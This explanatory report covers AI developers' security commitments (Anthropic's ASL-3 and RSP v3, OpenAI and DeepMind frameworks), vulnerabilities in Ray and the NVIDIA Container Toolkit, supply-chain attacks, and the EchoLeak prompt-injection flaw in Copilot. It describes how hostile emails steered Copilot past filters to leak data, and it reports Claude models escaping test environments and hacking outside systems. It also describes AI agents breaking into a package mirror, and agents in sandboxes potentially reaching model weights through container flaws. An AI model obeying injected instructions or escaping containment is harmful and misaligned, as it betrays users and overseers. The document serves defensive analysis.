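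Anthropic said it left out these strong attackers because it expected further testing to show that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That is plausible for weapons, since help aimed at novices is of little use to a government with its own experts. But a government might steal a model for its commercial value or its hacking ability, and the CBRN threshold doesn't measure either.

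Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders just as the standard came into use. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded every insider compromised by a state and every "sophisticated" insider. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees with neither kind of access, but not the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, should withstand insiders as well as crime syndicates.

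Anthropic called this a minor revision in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that the CBRN danger comes from large numbers of people using an unfiltered model. It argued that a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, is more likely to cause that than a theft is, and that few employees could carry out a theft. This argument is reasonable for an employee who steals a copy for one buyer, but much weaker for one who posts the weights online, because a single thief would then have given everyone an unfiltered copy.

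### The controls

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls. It considered six routes of attack: employees' devices, the software supply chain, physical break-ins, cloud systems, privilege escalation, and data exfiltration. Anthropic described four of the new controls in some detail.

- Limits on outgoing data restrict how fast anything can leave the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called its first version preliminary, and expected that the limits would in time be low enough for it to catch a thief before the copying was finished. In RAND's designs for this control, copying the whole file takes years.
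- Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This makes theft harder even for the insiders whom the standard leaves out.
- Only approved programs can run on company devices. Anthropic claimed this would block "less sophisticated malware", a suitably modest aim.
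- Sensitive code changes need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes, so this control partly depends on the model working as intended.

Anthropic covers vulnerability management mainly in its 2024 plan, which was not binding. It intended to build its software inventory by automated scanning, check all outside packages for known flaws, and cut off devices that fell behind on critical updates until they were patched. RAND has a similar rule from SL2 upwards and suggests deadlines in days, while Anthropic's plan has none.

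Some of this work was unfinished when Anthropic activated the standard. Its planned next steps included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, tracking how quickly it closed them, and treating risks sooner after they appeared. It did not say how many exceptions there were. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security and reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, but Anthropic itself judged that it met the standard.

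### What became of the standard

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks at acceptable levels. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASL-3 remains as a description of existing protections, which Anthropic says it will maintain or improve. For more capable models, the policy now calls for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of lists of controls specified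 in advance.

Three of the four thresholds in the version of 8 July 2026 deal with the theft of weights:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Probably about RAND's SL4 |
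| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Research into extreme security; central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Probably about SL4, plus protection against insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic thinks developers of the two more dangerous kinds of model will probably need protection against leading state-sponsored groups, but it does not promise to have that protection itself. It writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

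If a model reached the third threshold while Anthropic's security was still at ASL-3, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were adequate. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, until it matches them. Neither condition applies if a close rival has weak security, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by stopping. In that case, it may pause but does not have to.

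The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the decision. They explain their reasons in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the third threshold and the redactions hide important information. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

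Anthropic now sets out its detailed security goals in a public roadmap, which it can change more easily than the policy. As of 19 October 2026, it aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also said in the roadmap that its models might plausibly automate top-level research as soon as early 2027. It expected to have achieved most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the security improvements was several months later.

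A second goal was to learn what research would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks of the kind RAND describes for SL5. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. It was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they slowed people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

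Anthropic made other security improvements after Claude models escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. In August it announced that it would block outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters and let fewer human and automated accounts access the model weights. It also assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. No capability threshold required these changes. A rule that ties security to dangerous abilities can easily miss ordinary weaknesses, which an attacker or an agent can exploit at any capability level.

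### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented way of causing it. In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and a Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

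OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires "appropriate security controls" while the model is still in development. This is sensible because someone can steal the weights before release. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI requires all the relevant safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the company bases the thresholds.

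Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. The levels cover misuse, AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. METR found that each company's framework includes conditions for halting both development and deployment.

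OpenAI measures a model's biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a baseline without generative AI. A model therefore can't fall below either company's threshold just because competitors have released equally dangerous ones. Anthropic's thresholds don't change with competitors' releases either, but its decision on whether to proceed after reaching one can depend on what competitors are doing.

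### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a risk management framework for AI that draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance. The framework's central idea is that when a measure of risk reaches a set threshold, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. The developer should justify the match with a model of how harm could happen. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

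The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the practices of the top-scoring company on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
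| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 28% |

Most of the twelve companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other's practices. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post similar to a chief risk officer. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, where a company that combined the best practices would still score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states this, nobody outside it can tell whether a given standard of security is strong enough for a given threshold.

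Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, which may not match practice, so these percentages do not measure how secure the companies are. They looked at whether a commitment was present more than at how good it was. The scoring involves judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the framework behind the criteria. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% also predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

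### Should a developer bind itself in advance?

Critics think these policies leave developers free to do what they were going to do anyway. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pauses in development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only a good argument for safety, and that "they decide what is a good argument".

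A harsher version of the complaint is that Anthropic changes the standard to suit its release dates. Its record supports this only in part. Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and released Opus 4. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's reasons were insincere. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the permitted interval from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and poorer tests. On the other hand, it released Opus 4 under the stricter standard before it knew whether the model needed it.

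Anthropic defends its new approach by arguing that lists of controls for future models are too rigid. This has some support from RAND, which expected its own 2024 scores to change. But a developer can say which attackers it intends to withstand, and how it will test itself against them, without specifying the controls in advance. The ASL-3 standard largely did name the attackers, and Anthropic revised that part of the standard when it changed its coverage of insiders. The argument about rigid controls therefore doesn't justify dropping the promise to withstand named attackers for more capable models.

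Anthropic's other argument is that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protection will determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one will lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is stronger for long pauses than for security in general. A developer benefits from protecting its weights whatever its rivals do, because the weights are very valuable. Everyone else benefits less, though, if a thief can steal a similar model from a less careful company.

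In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI cautiously sides with Anthropic, preferring honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. GovAI values the new reports and roadmap but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In November 2026 Anthropic accepted some of the disadvantages of acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out the company's next steps on safety and called for legislation. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had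 set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how many were serious, but some of the issues had probably existed while Anthropic considered its systems to meet ASL-3.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a substantial time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back a model for security without waiting for its competitors. It is weaker evidence that the policy works, because the policy left Anthropic to decide both whether to delay and when to resume. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to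 address security*).

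## Ray and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit: flaws in the software that runs AI clusters

AI developers run their models on layers of software that other people wrote. Ray spreads the work over many machines, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects it to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. Both are widely used, and both depend on public packages. An attacker who takes over one of these layers can often reach the model weights and data that pass through it. Researchers have found serious flaws in both Ray and the toolkit, and ordinary scanning and patching worked badly on them. Many scanners did not report the flaw in Ray because its maker disputed that it was a flaw. The first patch for a critical flaw in the toolkit fixed only part of it.

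### Why Ray's maker disputed the flaw

Ray is an open-source framework that splits a job, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Ray is designed to run whatever code people submit to it. Until November 2025 the open-source version had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could connect to its job interface could run code on the cluster.

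In late 2023 outside researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of authentication, which Anyscale denied was a vulnerability "or even a bug" in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Anyscale argued that the security boundary lies outside the cluster, so operators must keep untrusted machines from connecting, and that anyone inside the boundary already has permission to run code. It also feared that operators would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect to secure the network, but it promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

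This reasoning holds for clusters that are sealed off, but many were not. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes ready-made deployment templates that opened Ray's control page to every network the machine was on, so an operator who used one unchanged could put an open cluster on the internet. Industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface. An exposed cluster has a vulnerability in its configuration, whether or not Ray's code contains a bug.

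### How a disputed entry drops out of view

When a maker and a researcher disagree, the CVE Program can tag the entry "disputed" without deciding who is right. Oligo Security found that many scanners skipped entries with this tag. Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not contain the Ray flaw in early 2024. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.8, so a team that ranked flaws by severity would have put it near the top of its list if its tools had shown it.

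The databases were slow to catch up. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now gives the score of 9.8. Red Hat's *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025) dates from August 2025, more than 20 months after the CVE appeared. The NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still has the "disputed" label.

Even a scanner that reports the flaw may not help much. The advisory database behind GitLab's scanner lists every version of Ray up to 2.49.2 as affected, with no solution available. A team that works only on findings that have a patch will skip it. The danger also depends mostly on who can connect to the cluster, so the version number is a poor guide to it.

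The dispute came up again when Anyscale kept its promise. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged "a missing layer" in Ray's security and announced a shared secret, or token, that every machine and user must present. Version 2.52.0 included it on 26 November 2025 but left it switched off by default. The security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE to this default the same day. According to the NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later at MITRE's request, because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the maker's security model and the entry conflicted with the 2023 one.

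The NVD hides rejected entries from ordinary searches. OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still listed the same default setting as critical, with a score of 9.3, after an update in February 2026. Whether a company saw the setting as a problem could therefore depend on which database its scanner used.

According to Ray's current documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. This change comes about three years after the original report, and operators can still switch authentication off.

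### What attackers did with open clusters

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them mining cryptocurrency for the attackers. The clusters also held passwords for production databases, keys to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Many ran with full administrator rights. An attacker could have stolen models or tampered with them during training, although there is much stronger evidence of mining than of model theft.

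Oligo Security estimated that the computing power of the machines within the attackers' reach was worth almost $1 billion in total, which is not a measure of the victims' losses. Its claim that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months rests on an internet address that had accepted connections since September 2023, but the first mining program Oligo could date was from 21 February 2024.

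A different group exploited the same weakness in late 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who used AI-written code, looked for clusters with expensive NVIDIA processors and fought off rival miners. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, but the clusters remained open and the attackers were back on GitHub by 10 November.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. So warnings alone did not stop people from exposing Ray. However, elsewhere in the same article they give the total as over 200,000 and call it a tenfold increase, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. The count also includes some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion of the servers were confirmed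 as vulnerable or compromised. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* was still citing the 230,000 figure in August 2026.

The news that month was about another flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer who was using Ray locally. An internet scan would not have counted exposure to this flaw properly, because the developer's computer was inside the trusted boundary and the attack came in through the browser. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added it to the KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies three days to act.

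That August, CISA also listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) describes it as letting attackers run code without logging in. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026) covers another Ray flaw, which lets an attacker delete jobs or shut down services. It only affects clusters with token authentication switched off, so those with it on were protected even before the flaw was discovered.

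### Who should have caught it

Anyscale could have shipped a safer default years earlier, and the people who wrote the templates could have kept the control page private, but neither could see a particular company's cluster. The company running it could have found the open interface without a CVE by scanning its own internet addresses, which is roughly how the attackers and Oligo's researchers found it. On many of the compromised machines, the attackers' commands were also visible in Ray's job history.

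Often nobody was responsible for looking for Ray. The Next Web describes it as the kind of system that data-science teams set up quickly and those responsible for security then forget. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* points out that people often install Ray as a Python package inside an AI environment, so it may not appear in a list of the company's applications.

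Oligo Security, which sells tools that monitor software as it runs, instead concludes that companies need such tools. Monitoring would have helped, but in 2025 the attackers hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's own display, so an operator would have had to compare that display with hardware readings. Closing the interface to outsiders is cheaper and works before an attack begins.

### A flaw in a layer that everyone shares

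Clusters usually run each job in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs and keeps them separate from other programs. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so they are a weaker barrier to attackers than virtual machines, which each have their own. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processors. To do this, it runs with high privileges on the host machine while a container is starting, and a flaw in the toolkit can give the container's contents control of the host.

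Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported such a mistake, CVE-2024-0132, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September. An attacker who controlled the contents of a container could take over the host. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) gives it a CVSS score of 9.0. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. That figure measures how widely people use the toolkit and is weak evidence of how many of those environments an attacker could reach.

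When several customers of a cloud provider run jobs on the same machine, a malicious customer who takes over the host can read the data in all the containers. The other customers are at risk even if they have patched every package in their own containers, chosen strong passwords and exposed nothing to the internet. They cannot fix the flaw themselves, because the provider controls the toolkit. Wiz found that in some services the flaw could lead to control of an entire cluster shared by several customers.

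A developer's own cluster also has tenants, such as research teams, training runs and AI agents under test. An agent that can choose which containers to run is in much the same position as the malicious customer. If its test environment shares a host with a job that holds model weights, a flaw in the toolkit could give the agent a path to those weights.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another critical flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw also has a CVSS score of 9.0. CVSS raises the score when a flaw affects more than the vulnerable component. If the damage were confined to the toolkit and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would be 8.0. The one-point increase doesn't depend on how many tenants share the host.

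Two common ways of ranking flaws would have given this one a low priority. Many teams fix machines that face the internet first, but Wiz warns that internet exposure is irrelevant to this flaw, because the attack arrives inside a container that someone chooses to run. CISA, in its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, though it rated the technical impact as total. That assessment supports a moderate deadline for the fix on a cluster that runs only the company's own reviewed containers, but it is a poor guide for a cluster that runs strangers' code or lets agents build containers.

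### Why a fix has to be verified

NVIDIA's security team discovered that the company's September 2024 patch did not fully fix the flaw, and Wiz withheld the technical details until a better fix was available. Version 1.17.4, released in February 2025, addressed both the original flaw and a bypass of the first patch, CVE-2025-23359. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that its researchers also found the patch incomplete, and that version 1.17.4 is still vulnerable if an operator turns on a particular optional feature.

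For more than four months, then, a team could install the patch on time, close the ticket and still be exposed. Amazon rebuilt its ready-made machine images with the patched toolkit within days, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). But every machine started from those images inherited the incomplete fix.

Scanners would not have detected this. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025) describes a check for the 2025 flaw and states that it relies only on the version number the software reports. Such a check can confirm that someone installed an update, but not that the update works. It also flags machines that run an old version but use NVIDIA's workaround for the 2025 flaw, which was to switch off the affected feature.

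Trend Micro advises companies to validate every patch as soon as they apply it. Few customers could have done so for the 2024 flaw, because the details they needed for a test were secret. They could still check that every host was running the new version, watch for further notices from NVIDIA, and reopen the ticket when one came. They could also avoid relying on the patch alone. Wiz generally advises against using containers as the only barrier between tenants, and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. The 2024 flaw also affected gVisor, Google's tool for stronger container isolation, so a barrier that uses the NVIDIA toolkit may fail when the toolkit does.

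### Poisoned packages

An attacker who can publish a harmful version of a package doesn't need to find a flaw in it. The attacker takes over a maintainer's account, or the system that releases the package, and waits for companies to download the update. Self-replicating malicious packages use each victim's access to infect more packages, as in the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026.

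The think tank Atlantic Council reports, based on OpenAI's disclosure, that one such attack affected a developer tool at OpenAI in April 2026. The attackers had compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests that has no particular connection to AI. Investigators linked the attack to North Korean groups. It put at risk the certificate that macOS uses to verify that a program comes from OpenAI. Someone who stole that certificate could have passed off malware as OpenAI's software, so the attack endangered the company's customers as well as its own machines. In May, another attack, called mini Shai-Hulud, may also have affected OpenAI.

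Companies commonly use three defences. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all the components in a piece of software. Pinned versions are exact version numbers, preferably with checksums, that prevent a build from automatically using a new release. With an internal mirror, machines download packages from the mirror instead of directly from the internet.

| Defence | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
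|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Finding every affected program once someone reports a bad package | The installation itself, and anything people added by hand afterwards |
| Pinned versions | Automatic updates to a poisoned release | A release that was already poisoned when someone pinned it, and old flaws that nobody updates |
| Internal mirror | Direct downloads from public registries, and very new releases if the mirror holds them back | A poisoned release that nobody detects during the delay, and a break-in at the mirror |

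A software bill of materials would show that a cluster contains Ray 2.49, but not that its job interface is open to the internet. Pinning software to a fixed version protects against bad updates but also keeps any vulnerable version in place. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, tells Ray users to look for old pinned versions in project files, machine images, automated build systems and long-lived research notebooks. A package mirror concentrates the risk in one server that many machines trust. In July 2026, AI agents broke into such a server.

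Waiting, say, a week before installing new releases gives other people time to discover a poisoned one. It also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quicker route for those, with a person checking that the release is genuine. The wait works only because others install new releases sooner, so if every company waited a week, fewer attacks would come to light in that time.

### Adapting vulnerability management to AI clusters

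An inventory of AI infrastructure has to start from what is running, which includes more than approved applications. Automated tools can look for Ray and similar packages in containers, notebooks and developers' laptops, and record who started each cluster and which networks can reach it. Each research cluster also needs an expiry date, after which it shuts down unless its owner renews it. This shuts down forgotten clusters, but occasionally stops an experiment that someone still wanted.

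Unsafe default settings belong on the same list as software flaws, each with an owner and a deadline, even if they have no CVE. A company can set its scanners to show disputed and rejected entries and have someone assess the risk each poses to its own network. The security team can test Anyscale's claim that Ray is safe on a trusted network by trying to connect to Ray from the internet, from an ordinary employee's laptop and from inside an agent's sandbox. If any attempt succeeds, the company has a vulnerability to fix, whoever is right about the CVE.

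Long training runs make it harder to time patches. In an invented example, a run uses 10,000 processors for 60 days at $3 an hour each, costing $43.2 million. Engineers save a checkpoint every four hours, and a restart takes two hours. Stopping right after a checkpoint therefore loses two hours of computing, worth $60,000. An unplanned stop also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, two hours' worth on average, which brings the cost to $120,000. Stopping every two weeks for patches would mean four planned stops and cost $240,000, about 0.6% of the cost of the run.

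Processor time alone is therefore a weak reason to leave a cluster unpatched for two months. A better reason for caution is that a new driver or library could break the run or change its results. Engineers can test the update on a few spare machines between maintenance windows and patch the cluster sooner if attackers start to use the flaw.

Engineers can update the NVIDIA toolkit one machine at a time without stopping the whole cluster, for example when they replace a machine that fails during a run. But according to Ray's documentation, operators must set Ray's authentication before the cluster starts, with the same token on every machine. A cluster that began without it therefore stays open until a full restart.

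Until the patch can be installed, engineers have to rely on isolation. For Ray, they can restrict connections to a few known machines and require a login for the control page. For the toolkit, they can switch off the affected feature where NVIDIA allows it, and otherwise accept only reviewed containers on those hosts. Both toolkit flaws take effect while a container is starting, so a host that starts no new containers for the rest of the run gives an attacker little opportunity. Agents under test and other untrusted jobs should move to separate machines, because they are the most likely to use unreviewed containers.

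## EchoLeak: a flaw in an AI assistant that a patch does not fully remove

Anyscale and NVIDIA could deal with the flaws in Ray and the Container Toolkit by changing code or default settings. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also involved the way a language model treats text, which is much harder to change. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, including Outlook, Word and Teams. It answers questions by searching the emails and files its user can open. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and Copilot could follow them and send internal data out of the company.

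The employee did not have to click on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot only had to retrieve the email while answering one of the employee's ordinary questions. The data within reach included chat histories, Teams conversations and stored documents. One of the flaw's discoverers told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk.

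### Five months from report to fix

Researchers at the startup Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, after about three months of studying how Copilot works, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and completed the fix on its own servers that month. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and that none needed to do anything.

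Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called the five-month delay "on the (very) high side" in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). He said it was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A developer can avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance who handles reports about a model's behaviour.

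EchoLeak is one of several similar flaws found in AI assistants. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in Copilot, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. A malicious email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox, but the data left only if the user clicked a link. In June 2025 OpenAI received a report of a similar flaw in ChatGPT Deep Research, a research agent that users can connect to their email, and fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing in its own logs.

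EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier for malicious instructions, its filter on links in Copilot's answers, and its restriction on which websites those answers could contact. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has since begun to remove some kinds of links and images from incoming text, and has reportedly added options to limit Copilot's outside communications. These changes block the route Aim found, but they don't give the model a reliable way to distinguish its user's request from instructions in a stranger's email.

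### Why the weakness outlasts the patch

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. The attack is indirect if the text reaches the model through an email, web page or document. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why this is hard to prevent. The model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as a single prompt. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything in that prompt, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

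By contrast, a patch can fully remove a memory error. Suppose a program copies 300 bytes into a space meant for 256, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and lets an attacker run code. A patch can add a length check so that the program rejects every input that is too long, whatever it contains. Engineers can get such a fix wrong, as NVIDIA's incomplete patch for its toolkit shows, but a correct one exists and a tester can confirm that it works.

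No known check stops every prompt injection. A filter that blocks one wording leaves countless others, and a model's output usually involves some randomness, so the same message may fail many times and then succeed. Developers can train models to prioritise developer instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C thinks these methods make attacks harder but impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, unlike SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Gruss is somewhat more hopeful and sees a long-term solution in redesigning models or applications to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

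### What gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises technology companies, researchers and other organisations to assign CVE identifiers. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, they may not refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. EchoLeak qualifies as a vulnerability under the rules because an attacker could use it to read private data.

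The CVE rules advise against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection, such as getting a malicious message past a filter, as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher who finds another wording that fools Copilot's classifier therefore usually needs to show what the wording lets an attacker do. If it exposes data because an earlier fix was incomplete, the assigning organisation may issue a new CVE or reuse the old one. If the organisation can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a CVE.

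Another CVE rule covers products that inherit a weakness from a component they use. Each vulnerable product gets its own CVE if the component can be used securely. Otherwise, they all share one. Separate CVEs make more sense for prompt injection, because a developer can often make a product safe by limiting what the model can reach. Someone who thinks language models can't be secured could argue for a single CVE covering all prompt injection, but that wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

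The maker of a product normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE. Anthropic gained this role for its own software and services on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. A maker has an interest in calling an embarrassing result normal model behaviour. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign a CVE, a supervising organisation in the programme must decide for itself whether to assign one. The rules advise against assigning CVEs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in an AI developer's internal research agent would normally get none.

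A CVE is most useful when customers have something to install. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected version numbers for GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). A company running its own copy of GitLab could therefore see whether it needed to update. The entry for EchoLeak has no version number and carries a tag for services that run only on the maker's servers. Microsoft published its notice purely for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The notice still has some value, since a customer can use it to reconsider what Copilot may read.

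### Two scores for the same flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while the NVD gave it 7.5. The ratings in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) show that the NVD treated the damage as confined to Copilot and assumed that an attacker could read data but not change it. Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond Copilot and that an attacker could also alter some data. Accepting only that the damage extended beyond Copilot would raise the NVD's score to 8.6. Microsoft's view seems more realistic on that point, because the exposed emails and documents belonged to other services.

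Neither score reflects how often the attack works, because CVSS has no field for a success rate. An attacker can easily send another email, so the attack doesn't need to be reliable. An assessor could still treat an unreliable attack as one of high complexity, which would lower the NVD's 7.5 to 5.9, but it would be more informative to keep the score and publish the measured success rate next to it, with the model version and the number of attempts.

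EPSS has a different problem with hosted services, where a flaw can still score high after the provider has fixed it. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than about 94% of the flaws it scores, although Microsoft had completed its fix for every customer about 18 months earlier.

### An attack that works once in a hundred tries

Suppose an attack on an assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and the assistant reads 1,000 hostile messages. The expected number of leaks is ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, so at least one leak is almost certain.

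| Success rate per message | Expected leaks from 1,000 messages | Chance of at least one leak | Tests without a success needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | About 3,000 |
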